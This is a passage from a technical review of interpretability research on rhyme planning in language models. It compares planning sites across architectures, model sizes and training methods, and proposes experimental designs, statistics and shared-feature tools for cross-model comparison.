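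Wang and colleagues asked how similar the features are in the two kinds of model. They compared Mamba 130M with Pythia 160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training corpus. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

The average correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. By this measure, changing the architecture made only slightly more difference than changing the seed. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Studies that compare planning sites across models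 should therefore use relative depth as well as layer numbers.

However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features matched less closely. A feature that represents "night" several words early would probably be among the complex ones, so we can't infer much about planning from a high average. The correlations also show only that two features are active on the same text, not that the models use them in the same way.

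There appears to be no published study that patches or steers a rhyme to look for a planning site in Mamba, RWKV, or hybrid models such as Jamba, Zamba and RecurrentGemma, which combine recurrent layers with attention. A hybrid could get the second line's rhyme from its recurrent state or by attending to "fright". A patch to the recurrent state might fail only because attention still supplied the old rhyme, so researchers would also need to block that attention.

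Mixture-of-experts models keep ordinary attention but replace each feed-forward network with several, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Ma and Rui's patch still makes sense in these models, but it may also change which experts process the text afterwards. "Scale" is also ambiguous, because a model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The open models in the rhyme studies all use every parameter for every token, so their results are not direct evidence about mixture-of-experts models.

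### When a model can write the rhyme first

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. The most common kind starts with a response of only mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, such a model can fill in many tokens at once and in any order. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright" as the first line of a couplet, it could write "night" at the end of the second line and then choose the words that lead to it.

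This changes what planning ahead means. If "night" is already on the page when the model chooses "dawn", the model is using visible text, not a hidden plan. For the model to plan internally, an activation would have to determine a still-masked word and influence the words the model fills in before it. Identifying a planning site would therefore require specifying a step in the writing process as well as a position and a layer.

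Trainin and colleagues compared diffusion with left-to-right generation on path-star graphs, using nearly the same 12-layer transformer for both. The diffusion model needed far fewer examples than the left-to-right model. It filled in the path from the goal back to the start, which made each step a simple lookup. When asked only for the first node after the centre, it had nowhere to write the rest of the path and needed about as many examples as the left-to-right model. They conclude that the diffusion model had found a shortcut and had not learned to look ahead.

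The diffusion model wrote faster but less accurately when it filled in several nodes at a time. On graphs with two arms and 20-node paths, its average accuracy per node was over 99% with one or two nodes at a time, 76% with four and 36% with eight. The model relied on having already written the previous nodes to find the next one.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found a similar advantage on graphs with five arms. Left-to-right models stayed at about 20% accuracy, while standard diffusion models reached nearly 100%, although some training runs stalled.

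These comparisons change more than the objective, because a diffusion model can also attend to text on both sides of a token. But attention in both directions isn't enough by itself. Frydenlund's model attended to the graph in both directions but still generated the answer from left to right, and it couldn't solve the task when the connections were shuffled.

### From one objective to another in the same model

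*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether a new training objective moves computation inside a network. It compares two 7-billion-parameter transformers with diffusion models that other researchers made by training those transformers further, Dream from Qwen2.5 and DiffuLLaMA from Llama 2.

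They estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to its answer and kept the 1,000 strongest. From these they calculated an average depth,

$$\text{average depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

where $A_\ell$ is the total contribution assigned to layer ℓ. The table shows this depth before and after diffusion training.

| Task | Qwen2.5 → Dream | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
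|---|---|---|
| Combine given numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Identify the right person in a short story | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |

The largest shifts were in the two tasks that depend on the whole text. In Countdown, an early choice of numbers has to take the final target into account, so the shift suggests that training can change where a model handles such constraints even when its size and basic design stay the same. Countdown accuracy also rose, from 24% to 48% in the Qwen pair and from 25% to 32% in the Llama pair.

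The extra training also changed the data and the way the models produce text, so Kong and colleagues don't attribute the shift to the objective alone. They measured each pair only on problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the Countdown set. Their scores show where important computation occurs, but not whether a particular activation holds a later word.

Patching works on diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a form of it to trace how LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B recall facts. In both models, the subject of the fact mattered in the early layers, while the masked position where the answer would appear mattered only in the last few. The two models differ in architecture and training data, so this agreement suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one of them. Rhyming might work differently, because the model has to choose a word that also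 fits a line it hasn't finished.

Tests of finished models are harder to interpret. Trainin and colleagues found that Google's DiffusionGemma did better than the left-to-right Gemma 4 on Countdown and Sudoku, but much worse on trip planning, largely because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. DiffusionGemma is derived from Gemma 4, but the two differ in later training and in how they produce text. The scores also don't show how either model plans.

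*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) takes the more direct approach of building a plan into the model. A diffusion process produces a vector that represents the meaning of the coming text, and this vector guides the model as it writes from left to right. To measure the vector's influence, the researchers compared each token's probability given a vector made from the true continuation with its probability given random noise. The difference shows that the model can follow a plan it is given, but the test doesn't measure the quality of the plans the model produces itself.

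No published experiment appears to have tested whether a diffusion model represents a specific rhyming word while that word is still masked, and whether changing the representation alters the words the model fills in before the rhyming word.

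## Where the results agree, where they conflict and what could explain it

The table compares the couplet results. It uses each group's own definitions of forward and backward planning, so a "yes" in one row can require more than a "yes" in another. Some rows cover several model sizes, and not every study tested all of them. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the model's number of layers.

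| Model | Parameters | Study and method | Forward planning | Backward planning | Site | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Lindsey and colleagues, transcoder | Yes, of a specific word | Yes | Line break (last word untested) | Not public |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not public | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, edited explanations | Yes, in about half of attempts | Not measured | Line break | Not public |
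| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | Nainani and colleagues, sparse features; Jacopin, transcoders and patching | Not found | Not found | None at the line break | None |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2B | Maar and colleagues, steering | Yes, of the rhyme sound | Yes, by regeneration | Last word and line break | Line break: layers 20 and 27 of 42 (48% and 64%) |
| Gemma 3 1B to 12B | 1B to 12B | Maar and colleagues, steering; Ma and Rui, patching | Yes | Yes, by regeneration | Last word | Early layers |
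| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | Maar and colleagues, steering; Ma and Rui, patching and steering | Yes | Yes, by regeneration | Last word, then line break | Line break: peak at layer 33 of 62 (53%) |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 14B | Hanna and Ameisen, transcoders; Ma and Rui, patching | Yes, mainly at 8B and 14B | Little, in the stricter test | Last word | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | Maar and colleagues, steering; Ma and Rui, patching and steering | Yes | Yes, by regeneration | Last word | Throughout the 64 layers |
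| Llama 3 1B to 8B | 1B to 8B | Maar and colleagues, steering; Ma and Rui, patching | Yes | Yes, by regeneration | Last word | Early layers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | Ma and Rui, patching and steering | Yes | Not tested | Last word | Throughout the 80 layers |

### What the studies agree on

In both steering and patching experiments, most open models depend on the last word of the first line for their rhyme, with Gemma 3 27B as an exception.

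The two models with a clear line-break site also use it at similar relative depths. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024), and Maar and colleagues steered it at the line break in layers 20 and 27, or 48% and 64% of the way through. Ma and Rui could steer Gemma 3 27B at the line break from layer 30 to layer 40 of 62, or 48% to 65%. Neither group makes this comparison, which is approximate because the two Gemma 2 layers are examples and may not mark the limits of the effective range.

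Two groups also found that a model doesn't use one mechanism for all its planning. The attention heads that transmit rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B do little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 uses different circuits to choose between "a" and "an" and to write couplets. A model can therefore plan in one task and not in another, so results on rhyme don't show whether it plans in general.

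### Universal, rare or absent?

Maar and colleagues say that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. But Hanna and Ameisen write that even large Qwen3 models rarely plan far ahead, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 2B improvises. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each group counts as planning.

Consider a model that starts the second line without regard to the rhyme, retrieves the sound of "fright" halfway through, and fits the last few words to it. This is close to the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen describe in Qwen3 14B. The four definitions would classify it differently:

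- For Maar and colleagues, it is planning, because steering at "fright" changes the rhyme and the end of the line leads to it.
- For Hanna and Ameisen, it is forward planning. It is backward planning only if the new wording leads to the new rhyme better than the original wording does.
- For Ma and Rui, it has a planning site at the last word and none at the line break.
- For Nainani and colleagues, it is improvisation if the features for "night" matter only just before the rhyme.

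Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both of the larger studies tested Qwen3 8B and 14B. These models' wording led to the rhyme in Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, which hides the first line, but gave no clear advantage in Hanna and Ameisen's test, which leaves that line visible.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that the model takes the new rhyme directly from the steered first line, whatever words come in between. Let *w* be the chance that the wording leads to the rhyme when the model doesn't do this. The total chance of reaching the new rhyme is then

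$$P = r + (1-r)\,w$$

and the advantage of the steered wording over the original wording is

$$P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}} = (1-r)(w_{\text{steered}} - w_{\text{original}})$$

The test measures the full effect of the wording when the first line is hidden, because *r* is then zero. If the first line is visible, the measured effect shrinks by the fraction *r*. Qwen3 14B reached the new rhyme only about 40% of the time under steering, so *r* can't be much above 0.4, and at least about 60% of the effect should remain. On these assumptions, which neither group tested, a visible first line could obscure a small effect of the wording but not a large one.

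Incomplete steering may account for more of the gap. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for identifying rhyme features has only moderate recall, so it misses many of them and their intervention may have left part of the old rhyme in place. A reasonable reading of both studies is that the rhyme influences earlier words in Qwen3, but only modestly and mostly late in the line.

The evidence for improvisation in Gemma 2 2B is also less direct than it looks. Rhyme features affected the ending only at the final position, but this is weak evidence of when the model chose the word, because an added direction has the most influence on the next word when it is right beside that word. When Jacopin injected ten randomly chosen features at every position, each one raised the probability of its own favoured word most at the final position, though by far less than the real rhyme feature did.

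The absence of an effect at the line break is more informative. Jacopin steered the line break in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B while the models wrote a whole line, and found no convincing change in the rhyme. His tests could have detected success rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder, which is far below the 70% reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Jacopin also looked for features that promote words with the upcoming rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, they made up 0.00% of the features active at line breaks and 0.28% of those active mid-line. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. These features don't seem to be concentrated at the line break in either model, although the check used only one prompt for each setup and would miss a plan in some other form. Jacopin calls improvisation the simplest explanation of his results, but also "an inference from absence".

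These findings are compatible with Maar and colleagues' results, because the sound of the first line can affect the end of the second even in a small model that has no plan for a specific word at the line break. However, differences in definition can't explain every conflict. Ma and Rui applied the same patch to Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and patching the line break changed only Gemma's rhyme.

Some apparent differences between models may come from the tools used to study them. In Jacopin's experiments, the strongest effect relative to baseline varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ranking of these effects followed the transcoder more than the model. In Qwen3 0.6B, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, but the injected word's probability was still below 1%.

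Steering vectors have this problem too. When Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' procedure, steering cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, but weaker steering raised Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points. Differences that appear under both patching and steering, such as the one between Gemma 3 27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, are therefore the most reliable.

### Why size alone doesn't predict the site

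The second conflict concerns scale. Gemma 2 9B has a line-break site, while Gemma 3 12B apparently doesn't and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't either. One possibility is that the number of parameters is the wrong measure, and that the site depends on the total computation used in training. A common estimate of this is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The table applies this formula to the figures in the Gemma 2 report and in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It leaves out the computation that went into the larger "teacher" models from which most of these models learned.

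| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated computation (10²² operations) | Learned from a teacher in pretraining | Line-break site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 | 2 | 3 | Yes | Not found |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 8 | 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 | 13 | 212 | No | Unclear |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Not found |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 | 4 | 9 | Yes | Not found |
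| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 | 12 | 85 | Yes | Not found |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 | 14 | 227 | Yes | Yes |

Differences in training compute don't explain the conflict. Training Gemma 3 12B took almost twice as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3 32B, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, took roughly three times as much as Gemma 3 27B and has no line-break site.

Size may still matter within a family. The site could appear somewhere between 2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters in Gemma 2 and between 12 and 27 billion in Gemma 3. If so, the threshold differs between the two families, and something other than size must set it. No result rules out thresholds above 32 billion parameters in Qwen3 and above 70 billion in Llama 3.

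The comparison between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B is less secure than the one with Llama 3.1 70B, because the clearest negative result for Gemma 3 12B comes from only five pairs of lines. The claim that size alone isn't enough doesn't depend on Gemma 3 12B, since neither patching nor steering had an effect at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Design choices that probably aren't enough

A design choice that explains the site should be present in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It should also be missing from the other models, unless there is a reason why it has no effect in them. Nobody has varied any of these choices and measured the effect on rhyme, so the assessments that follow are inferences from the technical reports and the couplet results.

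Post-training is the easiest explanation to rule out for the origin of the site, because Maar and colleagues found the site in the base versions of both Gemma models. Post-training could still weaken or remove a site, but this is hard to check in Qwen3 32B because it has no open base version.

Sliding-window attention is a more distinctive feature of Gemma. In a layer with a window of *w* tokens, the model at position *t* can attend only to positions

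$$\max(1,\;t-w+1),\;\ldots,\;t$$

A local attention layer can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, while a global layer can attend to the whole text. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, with a local window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one, with a local window of 1,024 tokens. According to Google DeepMind, Llama uses global attention in every layer.

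The attention window doesn't directly affect a couplet because it never hides the first line from the second. Even Jacopin's four-line prompts contain only 20 to 32 tokens, and when the token position *t* is no greater than the window size *w*, a local layer can attend to the same tokens as a global one.

The window might still have an indirect effect, because local layers could learn to work differently from global ones during training. Three of the five heads that copy the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B are in layer 28. That layer is local whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, because Gemma 3's pattern starts with a local layer and repeats every six layers.

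In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads that read the rhyme are in layers 30 and 31. Local and global layers alternate, so one head is in each type, and reading the rhyme doesn't depend on just one type of layer. The smaller Gemma 3 models have the same five-to-one pattern of local to global layers as the 27B model, so local attention can't create the site by itself.

Tokenization alone can't explain the 27B model's result either, since the smaller Gemma 3 models share its tokenizer. A large vocabulary or a separate line-break token could matter only in combination with something else, such as size. Maar and colleagues' check with single-token words doesn't rule this out. They ran it at each model's best steering position, which was usually the last word, so it provides little evidence about the line break.

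Normalization rescales activations to control their size. Both Gemma generations normalize the input and output of every attention and feed-forward layer. This normalization could help explain the difference between families only in combination with another factor, because the small Gemma models use it too.

The two generations control their attention scores differently. Gemma 2 limits each score *s* with

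$$s \leftarrow 50\,\tanh(s/50)$$

so that it always stays between −50 and 50. Gemma 3 replaces this limit with QK-norm, which normalizes the vectors that the model compares to produce the score. Neither method can be necessary for the site, because Gemma 2 9B lacks QK-norm and Gemma 3 27B lacks the limit.

Depth alone does not explain why Gemma 2 9B has the site. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, while Qwen3 32B has 64 and Llama 3.1 70B has 80, yet both of these deeper models lack it. Some minimum depth may be necessary, but it is unlikely to be what limits Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, far more than the minimum of two needed to copy a rhyme and read it later. Gemma 2 2B may instead lack the capacity to learn to use its layers this way alongside everything else it has to learn.

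### Distillation, training text and chance

Distillation is harder to dismiss. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the one token that comes next in the text. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to many possible next tokens. Google DeepMind writes the loss for one position as

$$L = -\sum_x P_T(x \mid c)\,\log P_S(x \mid c)$$

where *c* is the preceding text, $P_T$ is the teacher's probability and $P_S$ is the student's. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position in place of the full vocabulary.

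This could matter for rhyme if the teacher plans its couplets. At the start of the second line, the teacher would give more probability to openings that suit its planned rhyme. The student would then learn how the rhyme affects many possible openings, instead of only the one in the training text. Nobody has shown that Gemma's teachers plan this way.

Both models with a line-break site were trained by distillation, but so were Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, which have no known line-break site. Distillation alone is therefore not enough to produce one.

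Distillation could still be necessary for a strong line-break site. Google trained Gemma 2 27B without a teacher. If Maar and colleagues tested that model, as their funding page suggests, its line-break effect was weaker than that of the distilled 9B model, which is a third of its size. Distillation could explain this, but the two models also differ in size, number of heads and amount of training text. A strong line-break site in any model pretrained without a teacher would show that distillation isn't required, but no one has published such a result.

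The training text could also be a cause, if Gemma's contains more of something that encourages models to store information at line breaks, such as verse, than Qwen's and Llama's. Google trained Gemma 2 mainly on English text and added images and more multilingual text for Gemma 3, so neither addition can be necessary. The reports list broad sources such as web documents, code and science articles, but don't give the share of poetry.

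A model can learn to rhyme from text without learning to use the line break. Gemma 3 12B has no known line-break site, but when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme at least as often as Gemma 3 27B did. Maar and colleagues leave open whether the site improves planning, and this result gives no evidence that it improves rhyming.

If both routes work equally well, which one a model learns may depend on chance. Its random starting values or the order of its training text might lead it to use the line break. If so, training the same model again with different starting values or a different text order would sometimes give a different result. Nobody has done this with any of the models in the table.

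That both sites occur in Google's models is only modest evidence against chance. Ma and Rui's 14 models, together with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, make 16, of which six are Google's. If two of the 16 had acquired the site at random, the probability that both would be Google's is

$$\frac{6}{16}\times\frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{8}$$

This calculation treats all the models as equally likely to develop a site, whatever their size. Even so, a one-in-eight coincidence is common enough that there may be no cause specific to Gemma.

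## How to design a comparison that separates architecture, scale and training data

Gemma 3 27B may use the line break because of its design, its size, its training text, its teacher model or chance. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to measure planning the same way in every model and compare models that differ in only one respect. Such models are harder to get than consistent measurements, because developers rarely change one thing at a time and new models are expensive to train.

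### Choosing models and matching positions

The first step is to check that every model can do the task without intervention. Otherwise, a model that can't rhyme will look like one that doesn't plan. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word of the first line in every layer, which amounts to changing the prompt, only 15% of Qwen3 1.7B's continuations rhymed with the new word, compared with 87% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Any difference between these two models at the line break would mostly reflect how well they rhyme.

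Researchers can set a minimum rate of correct rhymes, such as 70%, and show weaker models an example couplet first. They can also keep only the prompts that both models complete correctly. Those may be the easiest prompts, and easy rhymes may need less planning, so it's safer to report results for all prompts as well.

The next step is to match positions in the text across models, because tokenizers divide it differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a procedure for two models, and *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any number. A program goes through all the models' tokens in parallel, adding tokens to whichever model's stretch of text is shortest until all the stretches match. Researchers then compare the activations at the last token of each stretch.

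After "fright", Gemma 3 has one token for the comma and another for the line break, while Qwen3 has a single token for both. The program would extend Gemma's stretch to include the line break and pair the line-break token with Qwen3's merged token. This is reasonable but not exact, since Qwen3's token also represents the comma. First lines without a final comma avoid the problem. In a recurrent model such as Mamba, the token after the line break is also worth testing, because the model may store a word one position late.

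### Searching for the site

A researcher who tests only the line break will miss a plan stored anywhere else. The search should cover every layer and every position from the last word of the first line to the token before the rhyme. Patching several positions at once may also reveal a plan that the model stores in more than one place.

A wide search has its own risk, because the best of many results can look good by chance. Suppose that patching has no effect and that 2% of continuations take the new rhyme anyway. In Gemma 3 27B, three positions and 62 layers give 186 combinations. If a researcher draws 100 continuations for each, the chance that a given combination reaches 7% is about 0.0041. Treating the combinations as independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

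$$1-(1-0.0041)^{186}\approx 0.53$$

The risk is greater in deeper models, which have more layers to search. The remedy is to choose the site with one set of couplets and measure its effect with another.

### Measuring the effect on a common scale

Every model should get the same causal test, because two methods can disagree about a single model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to look for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that matter most in six tasks, none of which involves rhyme. Both methods estimate each part's contribution to the answer without patching the parts one by one. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of parts as the number in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was only 0.23 when the two methods analysed the same task, but 0.56 when one of the methods analysed two different tasks.

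Researchers who use one method for Gemma and another for Qwen could mistake a difference in method for a difference between the models. The comparison of Claude and Gemma on the carrot couplet has this weakness.

Patching is a good choice for the common test because it needs no extra training and no multiplier. Raw success rates still aren't comparable, since some models rhyme more often than others. A better measure uses each model's own behaviour to set the scale:

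$$E=\frac{p_{\text{site}}-p_0}{p_{\text{prompt}}-p_0}$$

Here $p_{\text{site}}$ is how often the model uses the new rhyme after a patch at the site, $p_0$ is how often it does with no patch, and $p_{\text{prompt}}$ is how often it does when the prompt contains the new word. A value of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means it works as well as changing the prompt.

Ma and Rui don't report $p_0$. If it were 2% for every model, patching the line break in every layer would give an *E* of 0.78 for Gemma 3 27B and −0.02 for Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen3 0.6B, the formula would give −5, which is meaningless because the model hardly ever uses the new rhyme even when the prompt calls for it. This is another reason to check task success first.

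Expressing an effect as a multiple of the baseline would be less useful, because a tiny baseline can make a negligible effect look enormous.

### Controls and further tasks

Controls should show that a patch worked because of the rhyme it contained. Ma and Rui did this at the last word with a patch from an unrelated sentence, and a new study should repeat that control at every site it reports. A second control could take the patch from a different first line with the same rhyme as the original, which should change little. If the model stops rhyming after this patch, the patch probably caused general damage.

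A study that singles out particular heads or neurons also needs a random set of the same size and type. Li and Subramani use one to calculate how necessary a circuit is:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}}-\text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The numerator is the model's accuracy with the random set disabled minus its accuracy with the circuit disabled. Dividing this difference by the intact model's accuracy again puts each model on its own scale.

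Comparing a circuit with random components can't show whether it is specific to its task. In most tasks, disabling the chosen heads and blocks did more harm than disabling random ones. But with one of the two attribution methods, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks, so most of the parts that method identified seem to do general work. Researchers who find "rhyme heads" should check whether disabling them also harms an unrelated task, and whether disabling the heads chosen for that task harms rhyming just as much.

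The last step is to repeat the procedure on several tasks, such as couplets, the choice between "a" and "an", and code. A difference that appears only in couplets may reflect how much verse each model has read rather than how it plans in general.

### How many couplets a comparison needs

Ma and Rui patched five pairs of first lines. For the best layer at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, their interval of 48% to 78% implies that results for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.2. (Half the interval's width, divided by 1.96 and multiplied by √5, gives 0.17, and correcting for the small sample raises this to 0.19.)

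Suppose that a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.1 between two models and tests each on its own set of pairs. The number of pairs she needs for each model is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.2^2}{0.1^2}\approx 63$$

where σ is the standard deviation between pairs and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

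With five pairs per model, the smallest difference she could reliably detect is about 0.35, or about 0.4 after a small-sample correction. That is enough to distinguish Gemma 3 27B from models in which patching the line break does almost nothing, but not to distinguish a model that relies on the line break in 40% of couplets from one that does so in 20%.

Using the same pairs for both models can reduce the requirement, because some pairs are probably easier to redirect in any model. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across pairs, 32 pairs are enough. Drawing more continuations for each pair helps less. With 20 continuations and a success rate of 63%, random sampling alone contributes a standard deviation of

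$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times 0.37}{20}}\approx 0.11$$

Eliminating this noise completely would reduce the overall spread from 0.2 to 0.17 and the requirement from 63 pairs to 45.

Comparing more models requires more pairs per model. Fourteen models allow 91 two-model comparisons, and a researcher who divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among all 91 needs about 148 pairs per model.

### Shared feature dictionaries

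Patching can show that an activation affects the rhyme, but it doesn't reveal whether the activation represents the sound "-ight" or the word "night". Transcoder features can help with this, but training a set for every model is expensive, and the features of two separate sets don't correspond. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary of sparse features for two models, A and B:

$$\hat{h}^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \hat{h}^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B+b^B$$

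Each feature *j* has one activation $f_j$ on a given text, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each model ($d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$). If a feature for "night" had a long direction in Gemma and one of almost zero length in Llama, it would appear to exist only in Gemma.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, including the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of matched activations from the models' middle layers. To check the shared features, they used them to translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, where it had a very similar effect. Researchers could run the same check with a vector for a rhyme.

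The length of a feature's direction can be misleading. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the usual training penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways:

- **Complete shrinkage:** the penalty reduces a feature's direction in one model to zero, although the concept is present there.
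- **Latent decoupling:** the crosscoder represents the concept in the other model with a different combination of features.

To detect these errors, they find the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

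They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them showed signs of one error or the other. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts.

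This check compares one model's direction with the other model's activations, so it makes sense only if the two models use similar coordinates, as a base model and its chat version roughly do. For unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They use the map to translate a feature's direction, steer each model with its version of the direction, and have a language model judge how similar the effects are.

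A crosscoder can also miss a feature that really is exclusive to one model, because its training favours features that help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones. In the real models, most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of three training runs.

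A "night" feature found only in Gemma's part of such a dictionary would not count as evidence unless it reappeared in several training runs and steering it changed the rhyme.

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. It explained 80% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83% for a separate dictionary per model. A crosscoder they trained for comparison explained 68% to 69% for three of the models but only 23% for Gemma 3. Because the crosscoder fits Gemma so poorly, a researcher who found no Gemma feature for a planned word could wrongly conclude that the model has none. Studies should therefore report the variance explained for each model separately.

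The shared dictionary would need changes before it could help with couplets. Ognev and colleagues trained it on activations from about 85% of the way through each model, but the known line-break sites are between 48% and 65%. The features also match across models better in meaning than in effect. A score for how each feature influences the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, so a shared "night" feature could influence a whole line in one model and have little effect in another.

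Researchers can add a model to a finished dictionary without retraining the rest. Ognev and colleagues added Qwen3.5 2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, and reconstruction was 97% as good as with a dictionary of its own. This makes it more practical to compare features across quite different architectures.

### Circuits made of neurons

A feed-forward layer computes a long list of numbers, its neurons, and combines them into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can trace circuits through these neurons without training a dictionary of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such circuits can be about as small as circuits made of learned features.

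Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how well a circuit *C* reproduces the behaviour of the full model *M*:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. To calculate *m*(*C*), the researchers replace each activation outside the circuit with its average, and for *m*(∅) they also replace the activations inside it. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

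The method takes little enough compute to use on many models, but it holds attention patterns fixed when it estimates each neuron's importance. It could miss part of the rhyme mechanism in Qwen3 14B, where features for an approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line. The circuits are also still hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues manually picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions.

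Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary widely from one example to the next. They took the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method. The recurring neurons were much more specific to their task than the attention heads and feed-forward blocks were.

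A neuron circuit for one couplet may thus be a poor guide to the next, and researchers would need to trace circuits for many couplets. Neuron 500 in one model also has no particular relationship to neuron 500 in another, so comparisons between models have to rely on where the important neurons are and how they affect the rhyme.

### Released models that share text or design

Using more couplets and better tools can make it more certain that two models differ, but it can't show why. One option for finding the cause is to compare released models that already have most things in common.

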